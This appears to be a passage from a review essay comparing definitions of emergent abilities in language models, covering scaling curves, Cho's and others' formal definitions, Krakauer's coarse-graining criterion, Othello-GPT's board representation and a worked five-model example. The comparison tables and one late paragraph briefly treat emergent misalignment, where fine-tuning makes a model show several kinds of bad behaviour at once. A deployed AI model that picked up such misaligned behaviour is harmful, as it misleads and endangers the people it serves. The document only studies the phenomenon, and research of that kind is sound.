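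They tested it with an artificial language that had 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties. Its rules specified the grammar and which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. They trained a small GPT-style model to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words. Almost every training sentence was new, unlike in grokking, where a network sees the same examples many times.

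The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its score for matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Its loss fell suddenly, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and building sentences from given words. At around 10,000 steps, it began improving at matching entities with descriptions. The sentences it had seen could account for a score of at most 20%, but it reached 30% to 35%, so it must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

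The researchers explain this last change with percolation, the theory of how separate clusters join as links are added at random. Suppose that each entity and each property is a dot, and that every pair in the training data adds a line between two dots. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the model can infer that a lawyer may have other properties of a man. With few lines, most dots belong to small clusters and such inferences don't get far. A large cluster begins to form when the number of lines reaches about

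√(|E| × |K|),

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. With 100 entities and 400 properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs, but a large cluster begins to form after only about 200 of them.

This leads to the prediction that with four times as many properties, the model should need twice as much training before it starts to generalise. The scores for matching entities with descriptions followed this prediction. But for unscrambling sentences that depend on these descriptions, the training needed grew with |K|^(3/2), so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this, and the exponent moved closer to 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

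This definition is stricter than Wei's because several tasks must improve together, so a jump on a single benchmark does not qualify. But "nonlinearly" excludes very little, because few scaling curves are straight lines and a curve that is straight with one choice of axes may bend with another. The condition about structure is easy to check only when researchers know the structure of the data. They did here because they had written the rules, but nobody has a comparable list for the web. The researchers also detected structure mainly from the model's output, whereas definitions that require coarse-graining need evidence from inside the network.

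### Cho's definition

In an undated blog post about the dispute between Wei and Schaeffer, Cho, in *Defining emergence*, tries to say exactly what counts as a jump. Let x be the quantity a researcher varies, such as the number of parameters, and let z stand for chance influences such as the random seed. Let f(x, z) be the result of one experiment. The observed quantity y is the average result over chance, written

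y(x) = E_z[f(x, z)].

Then y shows "weak subjective emergence" if there is a point x′ such that

|E_z[∂f/∂x (x′, z)]| > |E_z[∂f/∂x (x̃, z)]| + δ for every x̃ with |x̃ − x′| > ε.

The symbol ∂f/∂x means the slope, or how fast the result changes as x increases. The formula requires the curve to be steeper at x′, by a margin of δ (delta), than anywhere outside a neighbourhood of size ε (epsilon) around x′.

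Cho calls this emergence subjective because whoever declares it chooses f, δ and ε. Cho calls it "weak" because one favourable set of choices is enough, a sense unrelated to weak emergence in Bedau or Chalmers. The definition does not require small models to lack the ability, and it also counts a sudden loss of ability because it ignores the sign of the slope. It excludes an ability that arrives in two equally steep jumps far apart. Averaging over z can also hide the split between successful and failed training runs that Zhao and colleagues found.

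For "strong subjective emergence", the steep place must remain steep under every transformation of x and y in some set. A researcher might, for example, replace accuracy with its logarithm, or the number of training steps with the overall size of the weights. Cho suggests considering all transformations that preserve order, but that seems too strict. Stretching the horizontal axis where a curve is steep and compressing it where the curve is shallow can turn any curve that rises throughout into a straight line, which has no steepest point. Someone must therefore decide which transformations are reasonable.

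Cho thinks emergence can be objective only when the experiment leaves researchers no choices. In his example, from earlier work with two colleagues, communicating agents developed a symmetric protocol between pairs only when there were at least three agents. The number of agents is always whole, and communication either succeeds or fails. He considers such cases less interesting because they are so constrained.

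### Two formal definitions from 2026

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, an unreviewed preprint, use a fixed level instead of a slope. They write s_λ(φ) for a system's confidence in a statement φ (phi) at scale λ (lambda), as a number between 0 and 1. The behaviour that φ describes becomes visible when

s_λ(φ) > τ,

where τ (tau) is a chosen threshold. If confidence falls short of 1 by no more than a/λ^α, where a and α are positive constants, it will have reached the threshold by the scale

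λ_τ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

The formula gives an upper limit, so the behaviour may appear earlier. If a task requires k such statements to be right at once, the limit is k^(1/α) times as large. Alpay and Alakkad present this as a way to reconcile Wei and Schaeffer, because confidence can rise smoothly while an exact score jumps. They report this pattern in tests of several current language models, although only one system got past the jump.

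Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, also an unreviewed preprint, use neither a slope nor a level. They write E(N, P, K) for the performance of a model with N training examples, P parameters and K training steps, and hold that emergent intelligence occurs only if the limit

E(∞, ∞, ∞) = lim E(N, P, K) as N, P and K → ∞

exists. They derive conditions for this, one of which is that, beyond some depth, no block of the network may increase the distance between two inputs. They conclude that architectures like GPT-2's satisfy the conditions and those like GPT-1's do not. Emergence then belongs to an architecture instead of a particular ability, and there is no size at which it begins. The existence of a limit is also a weak requirement taken alone, because a function that stays at chance level forever has a limit too.

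### Five models, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Suppose a developer trains five models in the same way, and "confidence" means the average probability a model gives to the right answer on some task.

| Parameters | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% |
| 2 billion | 14% |
| 4 billion | 20% |
| 8 billion | 60% |
| 16 billion | 80% |

Cho's procedure for such tables is to find the largest change between neighbouring models and check whether it exceeds every other change by δ. The changes here are 12, 6, 40 and 20 percentage points. The largest exceeds the next largest by 20 points, so the ability emerges between 4 and 8 billion parameters if δ is 10 points, but not if δ is 25.

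The choice of neighbourhood can reverse that result. Suppose x counts doublings in size and ε is 1.5 doublings. The comparison then excludes the changes on either side of the large one and includes only the 12-point change between the two smallest models. The large change exceeds that one by 28 points, so the ability counts as emergent even with δ at 25.

If x is the number of parameters instead of doublings, the slopes are 12, 3, 10 and 2.5 points per billion. The curve is now steepest between 1 and 2 billion parameters, but only by 2 points per billion over the second-steepest part.

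The spacing of the models also matters, because Cho's procedure compares changes while his definition compares slopes, and the two agree only when the models are evenly spaced. If the developer adds a model with 5.7 billion parameters and a confidence of 44%, the change of 40 points splits into changes of 24 and 16. The largest change, 24, now exceeds the next largest, 20, by only 4 points, so the ability fails the procedure with δ at 10. It still satisfies the definition if x counts doublings, because the new model is about half a doubling from each neighbour and the slopes on either side of it are about 47 and 33 points per doubling, a difference of 14.

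The threshold used by Alpay and Alakkad is less sensitive to the spacing of model sizes. With τ at 50%, the behaviour becomes visible between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the extra model only narrows the range to between 5.7 and 8 billion. But with τ at 10%, it becomes visible between 1 and 2 billion, and with τ at 90%, it isn't visible in any of the models. Their formula can estimate the size needed to reach 90%. In these results, confidence falls short of 1 by at most 3.2/λ, where λ is the size in billions of parameters, so if the pattern continues, confidence will reach 90% by 32 billion parameters and 99% by 320 billion. Neither this table nor any other can show whether the behaviour meets the definition from Shu and colleagues, because a finite number of models can't establish a limit at infinity.

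Two researchers who disagree about these five models may therefore agree about every measurement and differ only over δ, ε or τ. Writing the definition as a formula makes that easy to discover, which is better than arguing about whether a curve looks sharp, but it does not settle which value to choose. A company that wants to sell an arithmetic tool might reasonably set τ at 99%, while someone looking for early signs of a dangerous skill might reasonably set it at 5%.

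Experiments can refute the thresholds in the loss and percolation studies, but not a δ of 10 points. For example, a model trained on Du's corpus, with the same tokens and architecture, would refute the threshold of 2.2 if it did well on MMLU at a loss of 2.5. But those studies rely on terms that their formulas don't define. Du and colleagues do not say how well a model must do before an ability is "present", and Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal. The formal definitions also disagree about what kind of thing can be emergent. Cho looks for a steep place in a curve, Alpay and Alakkad for a level of confidence, and Shu's team for an architecture with a limit, and no choice of δ, ε or τ would make these definitions equivalent.

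## Emergence as a new internal organisation

Researchers can apply most of these definitions by testing a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Krakauer and colleagues argue that such tests are never enough to establish emergence. In their view, an ability is emergent only if the network has organised itself internally in a way that allows a new, simpler description of it, and if that description explains the ability.

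They take the idea from physics, where replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. To describe a moving liquid molecule by molecule, a physicist would have to track the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities instead, such as pressure and total mass, and still predicts the flow. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, which means that someone who knows them would predict no better by learning about the molecules too:

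P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary).

In practice, the two sides need only be close. In a language model, the details are the weights and activations. Suppose a model added numbers by keeping one internal variable for each digit and one for the carry. Someone who could read those few variables could predict its answers without looking at the billions of weights, so the ability to add would be a good candidate for emergence.

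Krakauer and colleagues require any claim of emergence to have at least a compressed description that still predicts the system. They add five conditions, "at least some" of which should hold, and discuss possible examples of each from neural networks.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description | A language model whose loss drops suddenly as it forms an internal representation of syntax |
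| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that needs a new description | A network whose learned features change their statistical pattern at a particular size |
| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and uses them | A model trained on moves in the board game Othello |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities | Units in a Transformer that represent abstract features |
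| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it with different tasks | Language models that extrapolate the behaviour of physical systems without fine-tuning |

The first two conditions require a new description as well as growth or sudden change, so a phase transition alone is not sufficient. Krakauer and colleagues apply this to "double descent", in which a network's loss on new examples falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They do not accept the curve as evidence of emergence, because simple statistical methods such as linear regression can show it too. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistics of a network's learned features changed in kind at the peak of the curve.

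### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Language models are harder to judge than liquids because training adjusts every part of them individually. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. For example, the silicon and oxygen atoms in quartz collectively generate a voltage under pressure. A "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, gets much of its structure from a complex environment.

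A pattern in a knowledge-in system may just be a copy of something in its environment. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal variable for every detail of the world its training text describes, with no coarse-graining. For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to identify both a local mechanism and the global property it produces. In a flock, each bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near the group, so the whole flock steers around obstacles together.

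They also write that if extensive training has "programmed" a global property, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". This repeats part of the definition from Bommasani and colleagues. It fits awkwardly with one of the paper's own examples of knowledge-in emergence, the kind of memory that Hopfield modelled, because he deliberately built that memory into his network.

### Why a jump in scores is not enough

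On this view, an ability can be emergent without any jump in performance. Fluid dynamics describes water well whether or not the water has just changed abruptly. A language model could likewise gradually build a compact internal mechanism while its scores rose smoothly.

Performance can also jump without emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only when it is complete. When the programmer adds the last control loop, performance goes from nothing to perfect, but the program has not reorganised itself. Schaeffer's team showed that exact-match scoring can also make a steadily improving model's score jump.

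They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions in physics. Water freezes as a single quantity, temperature, changes. A scaling curve also has a single number on its horizontal axis, but that number counts a vast collection of interdependent words or parameters. It is also unclear what the "phases" of an ability would be. To settle the matter, researchers need to look inside the network for a reorganisation that accompanies the jump, as Olsson's team did with induction heads.

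Even a network that passes this test would have only an emergent capability. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergent intelligence" for the use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems efficiently. Physicists, for example, reuse the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. A pocket calculator has many efficient procedures but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and monkeys developed the same pattern of neural activity by trial and error, but people could also acquire it within minutes from spoken instructions. They say that nobody has demonstrated this kind of internal change in a language model. Language models do change their behaviour when instructed, so the claim depends on what happens inside them.

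### A model that learned Othello

The best-studied candidate is a small Transformer trained only on games of Othello, with no ordinary language. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

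Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares were next to each other. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible. This copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

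They then used probes to look for the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from whatever information the network passes along, but then it should have done much better on the untrained network.

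The linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. The model also needs this distinction for its task, because the legality of a move depends on whose disc is whose, not on their colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, so this representation does not need a large network.

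A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Both teams therefore edited the activations and observed what the model did next. In the simpler method, Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by computing

x′ = x + αd,

where x is the list of activations at a layer, d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", and α sets the size of the change. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most likely moves and counted false and missing ones. Without the edit there were 2.72 errors on average, because the model was still predicting moves for the real board. With the edit there were 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

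*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from such experiments that the board representation causally determines the model's output, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds the evidence striking. Krakauer and colleagues call the causal evidence weak. That seems too harsh, since it is hard to see why editing the representation would change the model's moves so precisely if the model did not use it.

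But to meet their criterion, the board must make the other details unnecessary as well as have a causal role, and the evidence for this further requirement is mixed. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board before the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be using shortcuts that need only part of the board. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

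Krakauer and colleagues raise a related objection about compression. They cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that claimed the model's internal board amounts to a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. One such rule might determine which discs to flip after a move in one corner when certain nearby squares are occupied, and be useless elsewhere. If this is right, 64 variables describe what the network represents about a position, but no short description covers how it computes them. Whether the 64 variables count as a simpler description then depends on whether a researcher wants to explain what the network represents or how it computes it.

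Screening off can be tested more directly, because players can often reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. If the model's internal board screens off the history of the game, the model should make the same predictions for both orders, whatever rules it used to work out the position. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the claim with other methods and found that language models trained on many games predict a single move well. However, a model can do that and still make different predictions for two move orders that lead to the same board.

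### Whether nearly every network qualifies

If a single-layer network meets the criterion by representing a board, the criterion may exclude very little. Rogers and Luccioni make a related point about emergence in the philosophical sense. They accept that language models are emergent in this sense, because researchers cannot yet explain what a model encodes by examining its weights, but add that the same is true of most deep learning models, including a simple network that classifies text as positive or negative in tone.

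In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) accepts this breadth. One of his examples is a network that recognises cats. No single neuron or layer can do this, so he regards the ability as an emergent property of the whole network. He also stresses how sensitive networks are to small changes, citing a study in which changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion affected the result as much as choosing all the weights again at random. For Havlík, an ability is emergent partly because nobody can derive it from the behaviour of individual neurons.

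Krakauer and colleagues propose nearly the opposite test. They need a simple account of a network as evidence that its abilities are emergent, whereas Havlík's claim of emergence is supported by the failure to find such an account and would be weakened if researchers found one.

Krakauer and colleagues' criterion can therefore exclude some networks, at least in principle. They quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who traced computations inside a language model in 2025 and found "massive complexity" behind its answers even in relatively simple cases. If explaining each answer takes an enormous diagram, nobody has a simpler description of the model. The tone classifier, by contrast, might easily meet the criterion if one internal number tracked how positive a text is and predicted the output. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that the classifier was trained to produce that result,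 but then its training history rather than its internal organisation would decide whether it showed emergence. They also give no figure for how much shorter than a list of the weights a description must be.

### Evidence from inside language models

This definition is also hard to apply in practice. Krakauer and colleagues admit that researchers know little about whether language models contain such structures, and they conclude that the evidence for emergence is incomplete for every kind of ability they consider. Researchers can benchmark thousands of models in the time it takes to understand one mechanism in one of them, so they have not looked for such structures behind most abilities called emergent.

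Versions of the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci show a change of opinion about what counts as emergence. The first, from March 2025, covered about 100 papers, most of which, by Krakauer and colleagues' account, equated emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously. In a paper submitted that June, Krakauer and colleagues used the survey to illustrate how the field had lost sight of coarse-graining. A later version of the survey, which includes work from 2026, presents and accepts their argument. It advocates a "mechanistic perspective" and treats an identified change inside a network as stronger evidence of emergence than any curve of scores.

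The later version keeps the older definitions alongside the new criterion. It still argues, against Schaeffer's team, that the jumps are real. It also calls some internal mechanisms emergent because they appear only above a certain model size, which is Wei's definition applied to components instead of tasks.

One of the studies it describes, by Yang and colleagues (2025), comes close to meeting the criterion. They examined how models continue patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third words are the same, and ABB, in which the last two are. Some attention heads in the early layers replace each word with a variable that marks its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and later heads turn that variable back into a word. A simple decoder identified the variables with more than 98% accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on.

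In the middle step, the specific words in the prompt no longer matter, so the variables appear to screen them off. Yang and colleagues combined several methods, including switching heads off, and found the same three stages in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families. But they studied only three kinds of reasoning task, and a mechanism that handles short patterns may not explain how a model reasons in general.

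Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads of the first kind and did badly on the task. The ability seems to be absent in small models and to arrive with a new internal organisation, which would meet both Wei's definition of emergence and that of Krakauer and colleagues. But GPT-2 is also much older than the other models and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not show that size made the difference.

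Chen and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, looked for a representation that does not depend on any one language. In 20 open models, fewer than 1% of neurons were related to particular languages, and some of these were active in all six languages tested. Switching off the shared neurons did disproportionately more damage than switching off neurons specific to one language, especially in newer models. This suggests that the models use some of the same machinery for different languages, but identifying the neurons that matter does not yet provide a description that predicts what a model will do.

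### Order from local interaction

A 2026 paper sets a condition that no Transformer can meet. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, returns to what he regards as the original sense of emergence, order that grows when many simple components interact without a coordinator. (He is not the Jason Wei whose definition is discussed above.) He requires four things of the process:

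- each position depends only on a neighbourhood of fixed size;
- all positions follow the same rule;
- nothing outside the system decides the order of updates;
- all positions update at the same time.

The Game of Life, which Bedau used to illustrate weak emergence, meets all four conditions. Attention does not, because it lets a token draw directly on distant tokens, and Zichao Wei classes it as a form of global coordination. Hopfield's network does not meet all four either, because any neuron can connect to any other and neurons update at random times.

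He tested the idea by training a grid of cells, with 18,658 trainable parameters, to decide whether expressions such as "a + b × c" were well formed. Each cell repeatedly updated its state from its immediate neighbours and from two tokens of the expression, one for its row and one for its column. Training corrected only the answer in one corner cell. The system learned from expressions of up to 12 tokens and made no errors in tests on expressions of up to 1,000 tokens. It failed on deeply nested brackets until he added more of them to the training data.

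The other cells organised themselves without direct supervision. Their pattern correlated at about 0.71 with the chart that a standard parsing algorithm fills in. For three other grammars the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.25. On two languages too simple to need such a chart, the grid stayed almost uniform. When he added noise or reset every cell to zero, the pattern grew back and accuracy returned to 100%. When he shuffled the cells' positions at every step, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

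These results are good evidence that local updates can produce useful global order, but the process is less local than the four conditions suggest. A cell far from the diagonal receives two widely separated tokens directly at every step, so the tokens do not have to reach it through neighbouring cells. The shared rule was also learned using the correct verdict for the whole expression, which makes this a knowledge-in system.

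Zichao Wei says he does not yet know how the pattern is organised or what individual cells encode. So although the grid meets his own definition, it does not yet meet the one from Krakauer and colleagues, which requires a simpler description that predicts what the system will do. The word-pattern mechanism that Yang's team found does offer such a description, at least for a few tasks, but it consists of attention heads, so it cannot be emergent by Zichao Wei's definition.

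## Which elements recur and where the definitions part

Several papers have tried to classify the definitions, and their classifications differ. Rogers and Luccioni list four uses of "emergent", for a property that: (1) developers did not explicitly train for, (2) the model learned in pre-training, (3) larger models have and smaller ones lack, or (4) appears sharply and unpredictably as models grow. They suspect that the third use adds little to the second. If a large model and a small one are both trained on text that resembles the test, the large one should do better simply because it has more capacity to learn from that text.

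This is a fair warning about what a comparison of sizes can't rule out, but the two uses aren't equivalent, because "learned" describes where an ability came from and Wei's definition describes which models have it. Rogers and Luccioni also ask what an "ability" is. In practice it is usually a task, and the evidence is a score on one set of questions. BIG-bench blurs the difference between a task and a data set by naming some data sets as if they were tasks, such as "IPA transliterate". Rogers and Luccioni's list has no entry for a new internal organisation, which they discuss separately as a topic in philosophy.

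Krakauer and colleagues distinguish claims about emergence that concern sharp improvements with scale, capabilities that nobody specifically trained for, and internal "world models" such as Othello-GPT's board. These groups overlap, since they earlier cite the Othello study as an example of a capability that nobody trained for. They also write of "surprising or sudden jumps", which groups surprise with suddenness, although either can occur without the other.

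The list of definitions in the survey by Berti and colleagues is mostly historical. It starts with Lewes, Anderson and Hopfield, continues with Wei and the popular equation of emergent abilities with in-context learning, and ends with Krakauer. The passage quoted from Lewes is about evolution passing through stages in a fixed order, not his distinction between resultants and emergents. Schaeffer's narrower definition has no entry, although the survey discusses his argument at length. The list shows how the word's meaning changed, but readers have to work out from the quotations whether two definitions conflict.

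The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes the simplest division in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer*, between two related meanings of emergence. The first comes from complex systems and covers all deep learning, because nobody can easily predict a network's internal properties from its individual parameters. The second applies to language models. This division helps newcomers, but most of the disagreement in machine learning is about the second meaning.

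All of these lists treat a definition as a single item, whereas most definitions combine several requirements.

### The definitions element by element

The table below breaks each definition into its elements. "Yes" means that the definition requires the element, "no" that the paper explicitly does not require it, and "not stated" that the definition does not mention it. Wei's team has two rows because its one-sentence definition requires less than the explanation that follows it.

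| Whose definition | What emerges | What varies | Absent below a threshold | Abrupt | Unpredictable | Not trained for | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | A system's behaviour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Steinhardt | A qualitative change | Scale | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
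| Wei and colleagues, one sentence | An ability | Model scale | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wei and colleagues, with explanation | An ability | Model scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | An ability | Model scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Du and colleagues | An ability | Pre-training loss | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
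| Lubana and colleagues | A learned structure, observed through abilities | Data, computation or parameters | Not stated | Nonlinear | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Cho | Any measured result | Any quantity | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alpay and Alakkad | A behaviour | Scale | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shu and colleagues | The intelligence of an architecture | Data, parameters and training steps | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
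| Krakauer and colleagues | A capability with a new internal organisation | Not fixed | Not stated | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Domingues and colleagues | Misaligned behaviour | Fine-tuning data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Absence below a threshold is the most common requirement, but only five of the twelve rows have a "yes" for it. Only two have a "yes" for unpredictability, although it is the element that makes emergence sound alarming.

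Schaeffer's row matches the longer version of Wei's definition but differs from the one-sentence version in the abruptness and unpredictability columns. His evidence about metrics concerns only those two properties, so a defender of Wei can give up the explanation for a particular ability and still keep the one-sentence definition.

Later papers often quote the one-sentence definition from Wei's team but use the term in the sense given by the team's explanation. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes emergence as "a sudden improvement" in performance when a key factor increases. It cites Wei's team for this description, then quotes their definition, which doesn't mention suddenness. The same passage calls a concrete definition "elusive". In 2026, Shu and colleagues still quoted Wei's definition and the sentence about extrapolation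 as the standard account before proposing their own definition in terms of a limit.

Two of the elements also play different roles in different texts. In 2022, Wei and colleagues treated unpredictability as a consequence of their definition. Wei's 2023 blog post lists it among the reasons why emergent abilities are notable, along with the fact that the trainer did not explicitly specify them. An ability that lacked either property would still count as emergent in the post, because they are reasons for interest rather than conditions for emergence.

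The definitions disagree less about what varies than that column suggests. Wei's team thought it might be wise to view emergence "as a function of many correlated variables", and plotted some scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure computed directly from the loss. Du and colleagues defined emergence by a threshold in the loss, developing an option that Wei's paper had left open. Their definition matches Wei's in every other column.

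Lubana and colleagues are the most explicit about what emerges. They write that "what is emergent is a structure", and they treat the change in the model's capabilities as only what researchers observe. Wei, by contrast, calls the change in capabilities itself emergence. Physicists detect the structure of a crystal with an order parameter, a quantity that shows whether the structure has formed, and Lubana's team wants similar measures for neural networks.

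### Four cases

A definition is easier to judge by what it includes, so the next table applies five of the definitions to GPT-3's three-digit addition, its few-shot learning, Othello-GPT's internal board and emergent misalignment. Some verdicts come from the papers, and the rest follow from the wording of the definitions and the available evidence.

| Whose definition | Three-digit addition | Few-shot learning | Othello board | Emergent misalignment |
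|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, one sentence | Yes, within GPT-3 | Depends on the measure | No | Does not apply |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Probably not | Undecided | No | Does not apply |
| Lubana and colleagues | Undecided | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly | Undecided |

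The definitions conflict most directly over addition. Wei's team lists it as emergent at 13 billion parameters. A Quanta Magazine article (2024) reports that the ability to add "isn't emergent" but gradual and predictable when researchers score it digit by digit. Schaeffer's team tested longer sums than Wei's team did, so applying this result to three-digit sums is an inference. Neither side disputes the exact-match scores, but they disagree about whether those scores are the right evidence and whether gradual improvement would count as emergence.

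Lubana's definition requires that related tasks improve together and that the network has learned a structure they share. Addition and subtraction seem to meet the first requirement, since Wei's team gives them the same threshold, 13 billion parameters for three digits and 175 billion for four or five. But test scores can't show whether the network has learned a shared structure, perhaps a general way of carrying and borrowing.

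Few-shot learning was Bommasani's main example of emergence. Lubana and colleagues accept it too, because a model that learns to use its context improves at many tasks at once. It fits less easily into Wei's definition. Wei and colleagues mostly use few-shot prompting to test whether other abilities have emerged. Under their definition, whether few-shot learning is itself emergent depends on how researchers measure it and how strong it must be, because GPT-2 already showed faint signs of it.

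*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a position that none of the five definitions quite captures. It doubts that in-context learning is a phase transition in the technical sense, but considers it intuitively clear that in-context learning gives larger models a qualitatively different set of capabilities. That difference would be enough to count as emergence under Steinhardt's definition.

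The Othello board reverses the pattern for addition. Bommasani's definition includes it because the researchers trained the model only to predict moves and never gave it a board. Wei's excludes it because even a single-layer version of the model represents the board. Krakauer and colleagues note that the Othello claim did not involve scaling. They doubt the causal evidence but still discuss the board as a possible case of emergence, and it comes closer than the other cases to satisfying their definition.

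Researchers studying emergent misalignment compare one model before and after fine-tuning, so the definitions of Wei and Schaeffer, which compare models of different sizes, don't apply unless someone also varies the size. Lubana's definition could apply if the amount of fine-tuning data were varied. Several kinds of bad behaviour do increase together, and a "persona" inside the network could be the structure behind them. However, on the persona account the model acquired that structure in pre-training, before the behaviour changed, whereas under Lubana's definition the structure and the capability develop together.

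Bommasani's definition includes all four cases, so it can't distinguish them. Krakauer's doesn't clearly include or exclude any of them, mainly because it requires evidence about internal mechanisms that researchers don't have. Better experiments could change its "undecided" entries to a yes or a no, but they couldn't resolve the disagreement between Bommasani's and Wei's definitions on the Othello board, because those two classify the same facts in opposite ways.

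### Whether the change must be abrupt

Whether GPT-3's addition improved abruptly is a question of fact, but the existing data can't answer it. Rogers and Luccioni expect that models between the usual sizes of 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters would show a smooth transition. To test this, researchers would have to train models at several intermediate sizes, with several random seeds at each size, and use enough test questions to detect rare successes. The jump would be real if the probability of a correct answer consistently stayed nearly flat and then rose steeply between the same two neighbouring sizes across runs.

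The metric has to suit the task as well. Lubana and colleagues object that a continuous metric may fail to measure progress. If the right answer to 10 + 11 is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a metric that counts wrong digits scores them equally. But 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A model could get much closer to the right sums without any change in this score, so a smooth curve from such a metric is weak evidence that the model is steadily learning to add. Exact match doesn't distinguish the two answers either, since it marks both wrong. Researchers therefore need a reason for choosing a metric other than the shape of its curve.

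Even with complete data, researchers would have some choice of axes. Cho's stronger definition limits that choice only if its set of transformations includes more than one way of drawing the graph.

Whether a gradual change can be called emergent is a choice of words. Steinhardt and Krakauer allow it, and Schaeffer does not. Steinhardt's terms seem the most convenient, because they include a separate one, "phase transition", for sharp changes. A writer could then report that addition emerged in GPT-3 without implying that it appeared all at once. *Foundational Challenges* also warns that defining emergence by phase transitions may be too constraining.

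### Whose prediction must fail

Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecaster's information and method. In Wei's definition, the forecaster extrapolates from the scores of smaller models. On addition, the score of the largest GPT-3 model would have surprised this forecaster much less if they had seen the 13-billion-parameter model's results.

As Rogers and Luccioni report, Wei contrasts tasks on which researchers can predict performance from models using a thousandth of the computation and tasks on which they can't, even from models half the size. The forecaster also differs between the two groups, which is easy to miss. His example of successful prediction is the GPT-4 report. OpenAI knew in advance which test it would forecast and had worked to make its models scale predictably. The failures came from BIG-bench tasks, for which nobody had made such preparations. The contrast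 may therefore reflect the preparation as much as the tasks.

Schaeffer's argument has a similar gap. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper by Schaeffer's team does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". *Foundational Challenges* adds that smooth measures of progress make learning predictable only if someone can identify the right measure beforehand. It also argues that an ability can be emergent even if such measures exist, which is true only if emergence does not require unpredictability.

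A recorded forecast can settle the factual part. The forecaster has to write down the task, the metric, the data she used, her predicted score and the margin of error she would accept before anyone tests the new model. Otherwise, people can too easily convince themselves afterwards that they predicted an ability, or that nobody could have.

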